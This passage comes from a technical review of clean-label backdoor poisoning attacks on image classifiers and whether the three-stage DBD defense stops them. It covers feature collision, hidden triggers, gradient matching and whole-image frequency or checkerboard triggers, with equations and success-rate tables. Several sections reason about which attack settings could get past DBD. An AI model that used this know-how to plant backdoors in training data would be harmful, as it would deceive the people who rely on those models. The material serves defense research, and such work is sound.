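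The same applies, to a lesser degree, to CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. DBD failed there against Blended (99.91%) and Trojan, which uses an optimized patch (99.99%), and largely failed against IAB, which generates a different trigger for each image (83.23%). The Blended figure is especially odd because Huang and colleagues had measured 1.73% with the same network, dataset and trigger. The poisoning rate was 10% in the later test and 5% in theirs, but they had also tested rates up to 20% without seeing a backdoor. The two sets of experiments must therefore differ in something other than the correctness of the labels, and that difference may have affected the label-consistent result too.

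The results for CIFAR-10 with WRN16-1 are more informative. DBD kept the ASR between 6.61% and 14.23% for BadNets, Trojan, Blended and WaNet, so the defense was basically working on this network. Some of that remaining ASR is ordinary error, since the defended models misclassified about 30% of the benign test images. The label-consistent attack still reached an ASR of 100%, and the only other attack with a similar ASR was IAB, at 98.18%.

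The mislabeled attacks in this comparison included some correctly labeled poison, because the attacker drew the images at random from all ten classes. About 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images were airplanes, the target class, and already had the right label. Under BadNets, these 500 did not create a working backdoor on WRN16-1. The label-consistent attack put the trigger on more airplanes and also perturbed them. This combination should matter if the network learns most about the trigger from images it recognizes poorly, and a small network with a benign accuracy of 70% recognizes many images poorly. Poor recognition is not a sufficient explanation, though, because on GTSRB the same network reached only 79.46%, about 18 points below its undefended accuracy, and the attack still failed.

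### Differences between the two sets of tests

The settings for CIFAR-10 differ in several respects at once:

| Setting | Huang and colleagues | *Two Sides of the Same Coin* |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | 3, cat | 0, airplane |
| Share of the class poisoned | 6% or 25% | 50% |
| Limit per pixel value | 16 or 32 | 16 |
| Self-supervised training | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
| Trigger | square of two by two pixels | not stated for this attack |
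| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 and WRN16-1 |

Most of the evidence suggests that the tenfold difference in self-supervised training does not explain the conflicting results, although a longer run gives the extractor more time to pick up the trigger. Huang and colleagues trained an extractor for 1,000 epochs to map the feature space, with a limit of 16 and "cat" as the target, and the poisoned cats did not form their own cluster. A separate research group later ran the whole of DBD with 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18, target class 3, the small square and a quarter of the class poisoned. The label-consistent attack had an ASR of 0.1% there, and 0.3% on both GTSRB and a set of face photographs. In the same series, DBD failed completely against IAB on CIFAR-10 and against Blended on GTSRB, so the group's version of the defense was hardly more robust than others in general. Longer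 training may still contribute in combination with another setting, but it was not enough on its own for this attack to succeed.

The choice of target class could affect how many poisoned images DBD trusts, because DBD trusts the 25,000 images with the lowest loss, whatever their class. Airplanes are probably easier than cats for a self-supervised extractor to distinguish from other classes, so more airplanes, including poisoned ones, would end up in the trusted half. Choosing cats as the target would therefore favor the defender even before the perturbation has any effect. Huang and colleagues used class 3 (cat) as the target in all their main tests, so their results cannot show how much this helped.

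The share of poisoned images might also explain the difference. Half of the airplane class is 2,500 images, twice the largest number that Huang and colleagues tried. In their tests, going from 300 to 1,250 poisoned cat images had no consistent effect, but this may not hold when half the class is poisoned.

There is also some doubt about the 50% figure. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports how well DBD's split separated the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, and those figures add up to 5,000 poisoned images, which would be the whole class. They are also identical, to the last digit, for two very different networks. Benign accuracy provides a rough check. When Turner and colleagues poisoned a whole class, their model misclassified all of that class's untriggered images, which on CIFAR-10 would limit benign accuracy to about 90%. ResNet-18 reached 94.25% without a defense and 93.01% with DBD, so the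 stated 50% is more believable than the total of 5,000, and the split figures for this attack probably contain an error. In the results for one of the other defenses, three figures for the label-consistent attack are the same on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which also suggests a copying error. The split figures are therefore too doubtful to count as evidence against the appendix by Huang and colleagues, although they directly contradict it by implying that DBD removed the labels of only about half of the poisoned airplanes, no better than a random choice.

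The trigger may be the most important unknown. Huang and colleagues moved the BadNets square to five positions and varied its width from one to four pixels, and the ASR under DBD never exceeded 1.41%. They did not test a pattern repeated in all four corners, which is more likely to appear in both of SimCLR's views. If the comparison in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* adopted the four-corner trigger along with the rest of the attack, the extractor may have learned the trigger in stage 1. An ASR of 100% would then be unsurprising, since Huang and colleagues measured 98.50% with an extractor that was trained on labels and had also learned the trigger.

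DBD's successes on GTSRB limit all of these explanations. According to the description of the attack, the poisoned share of the class, the perturbation limit and the target class were the same as on CIFAR-10, and so was the length of the self-supervised training. Yet with ResNet-18 the ASR was 0.00% on GTSRB and 100% on CIFAR-10, so none of these settings can be enough to defeat DBD on every dataset. Many traffic signs differ only in a digit or a small symbol, so a perturbation may push a sign into another class more easily than it does an airplane. The loss-based split did remove all the poisoned signs with ResNet-18, as the appendix would predict. This explanation is still a guess, and the size of the classes or the form of the trigger could be responsible instead.

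No published result isolates the cause. That would require repeating the test of Huang and colleagues while changing one factor at a time, such as the target class or the trigger, preferably with several runs for each change. Computing time is one likely reason why nobody has done this. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports that one run of DBD on CIFAR-10 takes about 19 hours on a single graphics card, compared with about half an hour for ordinary training.

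## Feature-collision attacks when the feature extractor is retrained

The perturbation in a label-consistent attack lowers a surrogate model's confidence in the correct class without targeting any particular wrong one. In a feature-collision attack, the attacker instead alters an image slightly so that its features match those of a chosen image from another class. The features match in the model the attacker used, but a defender who uses DBD trains a new one.

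### Collision with a single test image

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, proposed the attack. Their attacker wants a model to misclassify one specific test image $t$, for example a certain airplane, as a frog. The attacker takes a picture of a frog, $b$, and computes the poisoned image

$$x_{\mathrm{p}}=\underset{x}{\arg\min}\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2.$$

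Here $f(x)$ is the feature vector just before the final layer. The first term pulls the features of the altered frog toward those of the airplane. The second penalizes visible change, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that reduces the first term and a step that moves the pixels back toward $b$. The result still looks like a frog, so a careful labeler labels it "frog". When the model learns to classify this image as "frog", it tends to classify the airplane as "frog" too, because the two have similar features.

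The attack has no trigger. The attacker never alters the airplane, and the model still classifies other airplanes normally. The attack is therefore targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor in the usual sense.

Feature collision works very well when the victim uses the attacker's extractor. Shafahi and colleagues took a public InceptionV3 network, froze everything except the final layer, and trained that layer to distinguish dogs from fish. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 test images they tried, each time with a single poisoned image among 1,801 training images. They note that the final layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit even a very odd example.

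"Poison Frogs" reports that a single poisoned frog image failed to get a target airplane misclassified when all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network were retrained. The network's early layers changed, which moved the poisoned frog back among the other frogs in feature space and left the airplane where it was. To prevent this, the attack used 50 different frogs and blended the airplane into each at 30% opacity. It then succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and for 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had recognized with the least confidence. Even these victim networks started from pretrained weights and trained for only 10 more epochs, which is much milder retraining than DBD's.

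### Collision with triggered images

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned the method into a backdoor. Their attacker chooses a source class, such as ships, and a target class, such as birds. The attacker pastes the trigger on a ship to get $\tilde{s}$, but keeps this picture private. The poisoned image is a bird $b$ that the attacker alters to match it:

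$$x_{\mathrm{p}}=\underset{x}{\arg\min}\;\|f(x)-f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-b\|_\infty<\varepsilon.$$

The victim sees only correctly labeled birds without a visible trigger. At test time, the attacker pastes the trigger on a ship.

One such pair would fool the model only for that ship and that trigger position. The attacker therefore optimizes many poisoned images together. In each round, the algorithm samples new ship images and pastes the trigger at a random place in each. It then pairs each poisoned bird image with a triggered ship image that is close to it in feature space, and adjusts the bird image slightly to bring their features closer. The features of the poisoned images gradually spread over the region where those of triggered ships lie.

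Saha and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of ImageNet classes, using an AlexNet in which they retrained only the final layer. They added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean images of the target class, changing each pixel value by at most 16. Accuracy on triggered source images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.2%. Mislabeled images with a visible trigger had nearly the same effect, reducing accuracy on triggered source images to 42.4%.

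These tests involved two classes and a known source class. With 20 classes, the attack success rate was 69.3% when triggered images came from a single source class, but 30.7% when they could come from any class other than the target. DBD is usually evaluated in the second setting, so the success rates reported for hidden-trigger attacks are often for an easier task.

Retraining more of the network also weakened the attack. For this test, Saha and colleagues computed the collision on features from the last convolutional layer. When the victim retrained only the final layer, the model classified 50.4% of triggered source images correctly. When the victim retrained all three layers above the last convolutional layer from scratch, this rose to 64.6%. The features used for the collision did not change in either case.

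### What DBD would do to collided images

Shafahi et al. and Saha et al. published their attacks before DBD existed, and the only clean-label attack Huang et al. tested was the label-consistent attack. The survival of feature-collision poison under DBD has therefore been inferred but not measured.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify ships with a small square as birds. The attacker alters 500 bird images so that their features on a surrogate model match those of ships with the square. The defender then trains a new extractor, without labels, on a dataset that includes these images.

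If the collision carries over to the new extractor, and the extractor ignores the square, the poisoned birds' features lie among those of ordinary ships, so the birds look to the defender like ships mislabeled "bird". If the 500 birds have exactly the features of the 5,000 ships, the loss is about 2.4 for a poisoned bird and 0.1 for a ship, so the defender deletes the birds' labels even though they are correct. In stage 3, the network trains on these birds with the guessed label "ship", which may reduce its accuracy on birds but does not teach it to associate the square with "bird".

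*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) bases a defense on a weakness of feature-collision attacks. The poisoned frog images sit near airplane images in feature space, so their labels disagree with those of their neighbors.

The attack is more likely to succeed if the collision carries over and the retrained extractor also responds to the square. The extractor then maps triggered ships to a region of feature space away from clean images. Because the training set has no triggered ships, the only training images in that region are the poisoned birds, and no nearby images have a different label. The poisoned birds can therefore have low loss, and a ship with the square would land among them at test time. However, the extractor is not very likely to learn to detect the square through self-supervised training, because no training image contains it. A general detector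 of edges or corners might still respond to it.

If the collision does not carry over, a poisoned bird has the features of a bird and the label "bird". It probably keeps its label, but the network can learn little from an ordinary bird image with faint noise. In the label-consistent attack, however, the trigger remains in the image even if the perturbation loses its effect. Abbasi and colleagues put clean-label and feature-collision attacks in a single category, but the number of poisoned images in DBD's trusted half has a different meaning for each, since a high number for a hidden-trigger attack could mean that the attack has failed.

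A victim who downloads the attacker's extractor and trains only a final layer does not have this protection. Neither would a defender who replaced stage 1 with a public self-supervised extractor to save computing time, since the attacker could compute the collision on that same network. The loss-based split might still catch the poison. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the final layer has about 5,000 weights for 50,000 images, so it cannot fit every unusual example as easily as the final layer in the dog-and-fish test could.

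Stage 3 gives the attacker another opportunity, because a perturbation that had no effect on the self-supervised features could take effect as the extractor adapts to the trusted labels. Shafahi and colleagues' test with a single poisoned image suggests that retraining the extractor tends to undo a collision. Tests on networks trained from scratch are more demanding, but those networks learn from labels throughout training.

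### Collisions rarely survive training from scratch

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced both attacks in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* and then changed the victim's training. The figures below are the percentage of trials in which the model assigned the chosen image to the attacker's intended class. If the attack uses a trigger, the image included it.

| Victim | Feature collision | Hidden trigger |
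|---|---|---|
| Close to the original setup | 92 | 69 |
| Pretraining with random flips and crops | 51 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet | 4 | 18 |
| Different network from the attacker's | 4 | 2 |
| Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Trained from scratch on Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 0 |

In the CIFAR-10 test with networks trained from scratch, they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images, changed each pixel value by at most 8, and ran 100 trials on each of three networks. The two success rates are close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. (Their separate figures for the hidden-trigger attack average 1.67%, not 2.67%, but this makes no practical difference.) The hidden-trigger attack also failed in a later comparison with the looser limit of 16 that Saha and colleagues had used, averaging an ASR of only 4.09%, so the stricter limit does not explain the failure.

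Attackers can make a collision transfer better by computing it on several networks at once. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) does this with a normalized feature distance, so that no single network dominates the optimization. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the effect with frozen extractors and 250 poisoned images among 2,500. Feature collision succeeded in 93% of trials on the attacker's own extractor and in 17% on others. Computing the collision on several networks raised the success rate on other extractors to 69%. The hidden-trigger attack, which they tested without this improvement, succeeded in 10% of trials on the attacker's own extractor and in 6% on others, with the same number of poisoned images.

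This is the best evidence that a collision could carry over to an unfamiliar extractor, but all the extractors had learned from the same labeled images. A self-supervised network learns from a different task. SimCLR's crops, color changes and blurs also alter images more than the flips and crops that had already weakened both attacks.

Feature-space attacks sometimes succeed even when the victim trains from scratch. Bullseye Polytope, another attack on a single test image, succeeded in 44% of 25 trials on Tiny-ImageNet, where attacker and victim used the same type of network. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded in only 2.33% of trials, compared with 26% for Witches' Brew, which matches gradients instead of features.

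### Gradient matching

A collision aims at a place in feature space, and that place can move when the extractor trains. Gradient matching aims at the effect that a poisoned image has on training. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, used it to build a hidden-trigger attack that works on networks trained from scratch. They start from the loss that the attacker would like the victim to minimize,

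$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(F(G(x);\theta),\,y_t\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is an image from the source class, $G$ adds the trigger, $F$ is the surrogate with parameters $\theta$, and $y_t$ is the target class. The attacker cannot put triggered ships labeled "bird" in the dataset without creating mislabeled poison. Instead, the attacker perturbs correctly labeled birds to minimize

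$$\mathcal{A}=1-\frac{\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}\|}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the poisoned bird images. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, so $\mathcal{A}$ is zero when they point in the same direction. A training step on the poisoned bird images then changes the network in the same direction as a step on ship images that contain the trigger and are labeled "bird".

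The gradients depend on $\theta$, which changes throughout the victim's training. Souri and colleagues therefore retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data four times while they optimize the perturbations. They also poison the images with the largest gradients. With 500 poisoned images, a limit of 16 per pixel value and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, they obtained these results:

| Version | ASR (%) |
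|---|---|
| Gradient matching alone | 33.95 |
| With surrogate retraining | 59.42 |
| With selection of large gradients | 63.49 |
| With both | 85.27 |

As in Saha and colleagues' tests, the ASR counts only triggered images from one source class. In a comparison on three types of network, Sleeper Agent averaged 80.47%, while the label-consistent attack averaged 3.66%, slightly below the hidden-trigger attack. The attacker knew the victim's type of network but not its initial weights. When the attacker used a ResNet-18 and the victim used a different network, Sleeper Agent's average fell to about 30%. Using several surrogate networks raised it to 53.60%, even though the attacker didn't retrain them and none was of the victim's type.

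It is hard to predict whether the attack would work under DBD. Stage 1 uses a label-free loss, and the attacker has not matched its gradients. Selecting images with large gradients would probably favor the defender, as would other ways of selecting hard images. An attacker could skip this selection and, judging by the table, still reach an ASR of about 59% in ordinary training. In stage 3, MixMatch's blending may not hinder the attack much. When Souri and colleagues tested mixup, a similar method, the ASR was still 69.75%. However, their victim used labels from the beginning, whereas stage 3 starts from a self-supervised extractor.

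### Physical objects as hidden triggers

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, compared feature matching and gradient matching with real objects as triggers. They photographed ten volunteers with and without accessories such as sunglasses, and combined their own cat photographs with an existing animal dataset. The attacker perturbs pictures of one person, which don't need to show the sunglasses, so that the model will mistake a second person for the first when the second wears them.

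Pretrained weights were not enough to make feature matching reliable. The face classifier started from a network pretrained on other faces, and the animal classifier from one pretrained on ImageNet. With 10% of the target class poisoned and each pixel value changed by at most 16, gradient matching had an ASR of 97.8% to 100% on five pairs of people, while feature matching ranged from 0% to 86.9%. On the pair with the 86.9% result, adding pictures of the target person in sunglasses was enough to reach 81.5%, probably because that person's eyeglasses resembled the trigger. On animals, with a tennis ball as the trigger, gradient matching reached 10.3% to 36.3%, and feature matching never exceeded 0.2%.

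Dao and colleagues also tested what the perturbations contain. They removed every picture of the source person, relabeled the poisoned pictures of the target person as the source person, and trained a network from scratch. With a perturbation limit of 32, the network classified 75% of the source person's real pictures as the source person, and none of 200 pictures of other faces. So the perturbations carried features of the source person that a newly trained network could learn. When the researchers amplified the perturbations, they could also see the shape of the trigger.

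This result could help either the attacker or the defender under DBD. If a self-supervised extractor detects the source person's features, it may place the poisoned pictures near that person, and their correct labels will look wrong. If it doesn't, the pictures keep their labels, and the network in stage 3 may learn to associate the trigger's faint shape with the target class. In that case, gradient-matched poison would be more dangerous than a failed collision, which leaves only noise.

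Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, add a third method, parameter matching. They report that all three methods produce effective poison whether the victim trains only a final layer or fine-tunes the whole network. In difficult physical settings, the attack outperformed mislabeled poison. But both cases start from an existing extractor, so neither reproduces DBD's first stage.

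Removing most of the poison may not be enough. In one of the 2024 tests on faces, a defense that clusters features removed 62% of the gradient-matched pictures and SPECTRE, another defense, removed 73%, yet the ASR stayed at 99.7% both times. It fell to zero only with spectral signatures, which removed 97% by looking for outliers in feature space. If stage 3 of DBD responds to such poison as these face classifiers did, a loss-based split that misses a quarter of it could leave the backdoor intact.

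## Clean-label triggers that cover the whole image

A feature collision works only if the victim's feature extractor represents images much as the attacker's own model does. An attacker can avoid this dependence by adding a faint, regular pattern across each entire poisoned image and relying on the victim's network to learn it. Features learned without labels may also pick up such a pattern, although defenses that discard labels assume these features ignore the trigger.

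### How a pattern enters features learned without labels

Many of SimCLR's random crops miss a small square in the corner, but a regular texture that covers the whole image appears in every crop. Enlarging the crop changes the texture's spacing. If the texture also survives the color changes and blur, both views contain it, and the extractor can use it to match them.

Stage 1 ignores the labels, but it still matters which images carry the pattern. A clean-label attack on "bird" puts the pattern only on birds, so the extractor can link the two before the defender uses any labels. A mislabeled attack puts the pattern on ships, frogs and trucks, so it isn't tied to one kind of object.

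Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, give a simplified account of this link. Let $x$ be a bird image, $r$ the pattern and $x_*$ the bird with the pattern. They assume that the extractor $f$ mixes the features of the two,

$$f(x_*)=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r),$$

where $\alpha$ is the pattern's share. With a plus sign for the second view, the similarity that training tries to raise is

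$$f(x_*)^{\top}f(x_*^{+})=(1-\alpha)^2f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+})+\alpha^2f(r)^{\top}f(r^{+})+\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^{\top}f(r^{+})+f(r)^{\top}f(x^{+})\right].$$

The first term grows when the two views of the bird match, and the second when the two views of the pattern match. The bracketed term grows when the pattern's features resemble the bird's, and its weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is largest when the bird and the pattern contribute equally. After such training, the features of a ship with the pattern point partly toward birds.

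The CTRL attack uses a pattern designed to survive SimCLR's alterations. The discrete cosine transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. CTRL strengthens the waves with frequencies 15 and 31, the latter being the finest that a 32-pixel image can hold. It changes only the color channels, not brightness, because people notice changes of color less. But the training turns each of an image's two views gray with a probability of 20%, which removes a pattern made only of color, so both views keep their color 64% of the time.

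### Self-supervised training followed by a classifier

Li and colleagues poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 10% of the target class, and trained a ResNet-18 extractor without labels for 500 epochs. They then trained a small two-layer classifier on 50 clean, labeled images per class. BYOL and SimSiam are self-supervised methods that match views without pushing other images away. The table gives the ASR in percent:

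| Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoned images | 9.9 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Patch in a fixed corner | 10.5 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Patch in random positions | 33.2 | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| CTRL | 85.3 | 61.9 | 74.9 |

Li and colleagues count all triggered test images, including those of the target class, so an ASR of about 10% means the attack failed. If every triggered image of the target class keeps its correct class, 85.3% corresponds to about 84% under DBD's definition, which excludes those images. The patch in a fixed corner had no effect. Huang and colleagues also used only a small square when they measured a low ASR for the label-consistent attack after stage 2, so their result is weak evidence about patterns like CTRL's.

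CTRL is less reliable than its abstract suggests. The abstract reports an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99% with at most 1% of the data poisoned. The attacker can add the pattern at different strengths to the training and test images, and the table uses 50 for training and 100 for testing. Li and colleagues raised the ASR from 36% to 99% by increasing the test strength from 50 to 250. A separate test at strength 50 gave 67.3%, so results for this attack may vary considerably between experiments. With SimCLR, reducing the number of poisoned images from 500 to 50 lowered the ASR by 61.2 points, to about 24%. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, the ASR was only 20.4% to 39.2%.

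With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed above 75% when Li and colleagues extended training to between 600 and 1,000 epochs. Tuning the whole network on clean labels, instead of only the classifier, lowered the ASR from 86.3% to 71.7%. Stage 3 of DBD also tunes the whole network, but the labels it trusts may include those of poisoned images, which would strengthen the link between the trigger and the target class.

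When Li and colleagues increased the pattern's strength in both training and test images, the ASR rose to 100% and then fell to zero. They explain that a very strong pattern dominates the features, so triggered images move away from the birds and form a separate region. Their classifier was not trained on any labeled images from that region, but DBD's final layer would be, because stage 2 also trains it on the poisoned images, all labeled "bird". A pattern too strong to work in their test might therefore still work against DBD.

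A second frequency attack supports the finding that label-free training can learn a global pattern. Yue, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in Frequency Domain*, select waves that common image filters leave largely intact. They set the strength of each wave to a fixed value, so the visible change differs from image to image. They report these figures for CIFAR-10:

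| Training | ASR (%) | Benign accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, then a classifier | 92.08 | 85.48 |
| MoCo-V2, then a classifier | 91.55 | 82.24 |
| Ordinary, ResNet-18 | 95.56 | 90.63 |
| Ordinary, DenseNet | 90.05 | 87.09 |

The first two ASR figures need some caution because they count images that end up in a class identified only after Yue and colleagues activated the trigger. For this reason, they call the self-supervised version untargeted. But they found that when the new task contained the class they had poisoned, the trigger led to that class, as the account by Li and colleagues would predict.

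Yue and colleagues do not state how many images they poisoned, and they limit the change to each image by a measure of visual similarity instead of a maximum change per pixel value. Their average signal-to-noise ratio of 24.11 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack therefore changes images more than one that may change no value by more than 10, so its ASR is hard to compare with those of the attacks below.

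### Four designs in ordinary training

SIG, which Barni, Kallas and Tondi proposed in 2019, adds the same sine wave to every poisoned image. The wave makes the brightness rise and fall across the picture in faint stripes. The attacker needs no surrogate model.

Narcissus uses a surrogate model to find a single pattern that makes images of the target class look even more typical of that class, whereas the label-consistent attack makes them look less typical. *Narcissus* (2022) requires only representative images of the target class, and claims a much higher attack success rate than earlier clean-label attacks while altering at most 0.05% of the training data.

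*COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator network to make a different trigger pattern for each image. The attacker alternates between training a surrogate model on data poisoned with the current patterns and adjusting the generator so that the surrogate assigns more triggered images to the target class. The generator also removes the highest frequencies from its output and blurs it slightly, to avoid detectors that look for high frequencies.

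An early version of COMBAT produced triggers with an ASR of 91.29% on a network trained without poisoned data, so they were ordinary adversarial perturbations and needed no backdoor. Huynh and colleagues added a penalty for triggered images that a clean model misclassified. This lowered the ASR without poisoning to 6.60%, while the ASR with poisoning was 97.73%. Anyone testing an optimized trigger against DBD would also have to measure its ASR on a clean model, because cleaning the training data cannot stop a pattern that fools clean models too.

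The checkerboard attack needs neither a surrogate nor training images to design its trigger. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, look for a pattern that differs as much as possible from the natural variation of photographs. Neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a pattern that changes at every pixel stands out. With a value $g_i$ between $-1$ and $1$ for each pixel, they maximize

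$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2,$$

where the first sum runs over horizontal and vertical neighbors and both weights are positive. No squared difference can exceed 4, and no square can exceed 1. A checkerboard of single pixels, alternating between $1$ and $-1$, reaches both maxima everywhere, whatever the weights. The attacker multiplies it by the chosen limit and adds it to randomly selected images of the target class.

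The proof shows only that the checkerboard stands out under this simplified model of photographs. To find out whether a network learns it, Yang and colleagues compared several patterns with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a limit of 10 per pixel value:

| Pattern | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64 |
| Checkerboard of 2×2 blocks | 33.93 |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.44 |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01 |
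| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.72 |

All five patterns cover the whole image, so coverage alone does not make a trigger effective.

The next table compares the four designs on CIFAR-10 under ordinary training, with the same trigger strength in training and at test time. Limits are on a 0–255 scale, and ASR is in percent.

| Test | SIG | Narcissus | COMBAT | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
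| 20 images, limit 10 (Yang and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.53 | 6.08 | 95.72 |
| 25 images, limit 16, or 25 for SIG (Huynh and colleagues) | 0.27 | 47.86 | 72.31 | – |
| 500 images, published settings, limit 16 for Checkerboard (Yang and colleagues) | 92.5 | 50.1 | 92.18 | 100 |
| 2,500 images, limit 10, or 25 for SIG (Huynh and colleagues) | 69.35 | 89.09 | 97.73 | – |

The two groups' results are hard to reconcile. SIG was stronger with 500 images in one test than with 2,500 in the other. Narcissus and COMBAT nearly failed with 20 images but did far better with 25 in Huynh and colleagues' test, which also allowed larger changes. Each group proposed one of the attacks and measured the highest ASR for its own, so the ranking of the older attacks is uncertain. The checkerboard's advantage with very few images is large, and Yang and colleagues averaged their results over five runs. They also poisoned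 each of the ten classes in turn and measured a mean ASR of 93.04%.

Yang and colleagues can succeed with randomly chosen images because how much the network learns about the trigger from an image depends on the probability $p$ that the network gives the correct class at that moment. The network learns little about the trigger from an image it already recognizes easily, but a new network with ten classes starts at about $p=0.1$, so every poisoned image initially has a factor $1-p$ of about 0.9. If the network learns the checkerboard before it learns to recognize airplanes, easy images are as useful to the attacker as hard ones.

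Stage 3 of DBD starts with an extractor that has already trained for many epochs and a final layer that recognizes most images, so the early period of large gradients is missing. Yang and colleagues' tests with pretrained networks suggest that good features alone may not be enough to prevent the attack. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, gave it a new final layer and tuned all its weights on 100 ImageNet classes. With 520 poisoned images, or 40% of the target class, and a limit of 16, the ASR was 82.13%. However, the new final layer started with random weights, so $p$ was low at first.

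### What blur does to fine patterns

It is unclear how well the patterns used to attack self-supervised training withstand blur. SimCLR, as Chen and colleagues describe it, includes random blur, but Li and colleagues used only crops, flips and color changes, including grayscale. Blur removes detail as fine as CTRL's finest wave.

Yue and colleagues measured this effect in ordinary training by blurring the test images. With very fine waves, at frequencies of 28 to 31, the ASR fell from 97.15% to 4.32%. With their usual waves, at frequencies of up to 10, it fell only from 95.56% to 86.12%. Coarser patterns required larger changes to the image, so an attacker who prepares for blur has to use a more visible trigger.

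The checkerboard is a clear example because we can calculate how much of it remains after a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. With a 3×3 window and $\sigma=1$, the weights in each direction are about 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27. In a checkerboard of single pixels, both neighbors have the opposite sign to the center, so the blur multiplies the pattern by $0.45-0.55=-0.10$ in each direction and leaves about 1% of its original strength overall. In a checkerboard of 2×2 blocks, one neighbor has the same sign as the center and the other has the opposite sign, so the neighbors cancel. This leaves 0.45 in each direction, or about 20% overall.

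Yang and colleagues' test results are consistent with this calculation. The blur with $\sigma=1$ reduced the ASR of the single-pixel checkerboard to 0.67%. With 2×2 blocks and 100 poisoned images instead of 20, the ASR was 70.84%, and doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised it to 99.84%. A weaker blur, with $\sigma=0.5$, did not reduce the original attack's ASR.

SimCLR's random blur therefore gives only partial protection. It could remove the single-pixel checkerboard from many views, and enlarging the crops would weaken it further by averaging neighboring pixels. But a view with little blur could still contain the checkerboard, and the attacker can choose a coarser pattern. COMBAT's patterns may withstand blur better because they contain no very fine waves. However, they differ from image to image, so it is less clear that the extractor would learn a feature common to all of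 them.

### The full three-stage defense

The tests of CTRL and of Yue and colleagues' attack use a self-supervised extractor followed by a classifier, which resembles DBD's first two stages, but they don't cover its loss-based split or semi-supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tried defenses that look for unusual features, reconstruct the trigger or add noise to the training images. Yue and colleagues tried a similar set of defenses, with image filters and network pruning. Neither group tested DBD.

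The ASRs for SIG, Narcissus and COMBAT come from ordinary training. *Narcissus* states that none of the state-of-the-art defenses it studied fully stopped the attack, but that general statement is no substitute for an ASR under DBD. Huynh and colleagues' main defense tests include Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and STRIP, none of which discards training labels.

Yang and colleagues tested the checkerboard against 19 defenses, but not against DBD. One of the 19, ESTI, divides the training set by loss, as DBD does. It starts with a small number of clean images, uses two models to find suspicious samples and moves those samples to an extra "trap" class. With ESTI, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 97.23%, no lower than without a defense, because the losses of poisoned and clean images overlapped. Unlike DBD, ESTI needs clean images and replaces suspicious labels instead of deleting them. The result is therefore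 relevant to sorting by loss, but it doesn't show whether a self-supervised extractor would learn the checkerboard.

If the extractor does learn a global pattern, DBD can do little else to stop it, because the poisoned bird images should pass the loss-based split at least as easily as other bird images. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded even though their classifier was trained only on clean labels, whereas DBD's final layer also learns from the labels of the poisoned images.

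If the extractor ignores the pattern, the model should have no working backdoor after stage 2, but the poisoned images can still reach stage 3 with their labels. SIG and the checkerboard add only a faint texture to randomly chosen images, so the sorting should not remove a larger share of them than of other bird images. In an average class, about half of the poisoned images would keep their labels. That may be enough to implant a backdoor, since Yang and colleagues reached an ASR of 74.41% in ordinary training with a single poisoned image. MixMatch's blending also weakens the pattern, but by no more than half in the blend that starts from the poisoned image. In ordinary training with 20 poisoned images, limiting the training pattern to 4 instead of 10 still gave an ASR of 95.92% when the attacker used the stronger pattern at test time.

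The conflicting results for DBD against Blended, whose faint picture also covers the whole image, do not settle the matter. The low ASR that Huang and colleagues measured shows that DBD can stop a global trigger, but Blended is an easier case for DBD than a periodic pattern. Different crops show different parts of Blended's picture, so the two views of an image may share little of the trigger. Most of the poisoned images also have wrong labels that the defender can detect.

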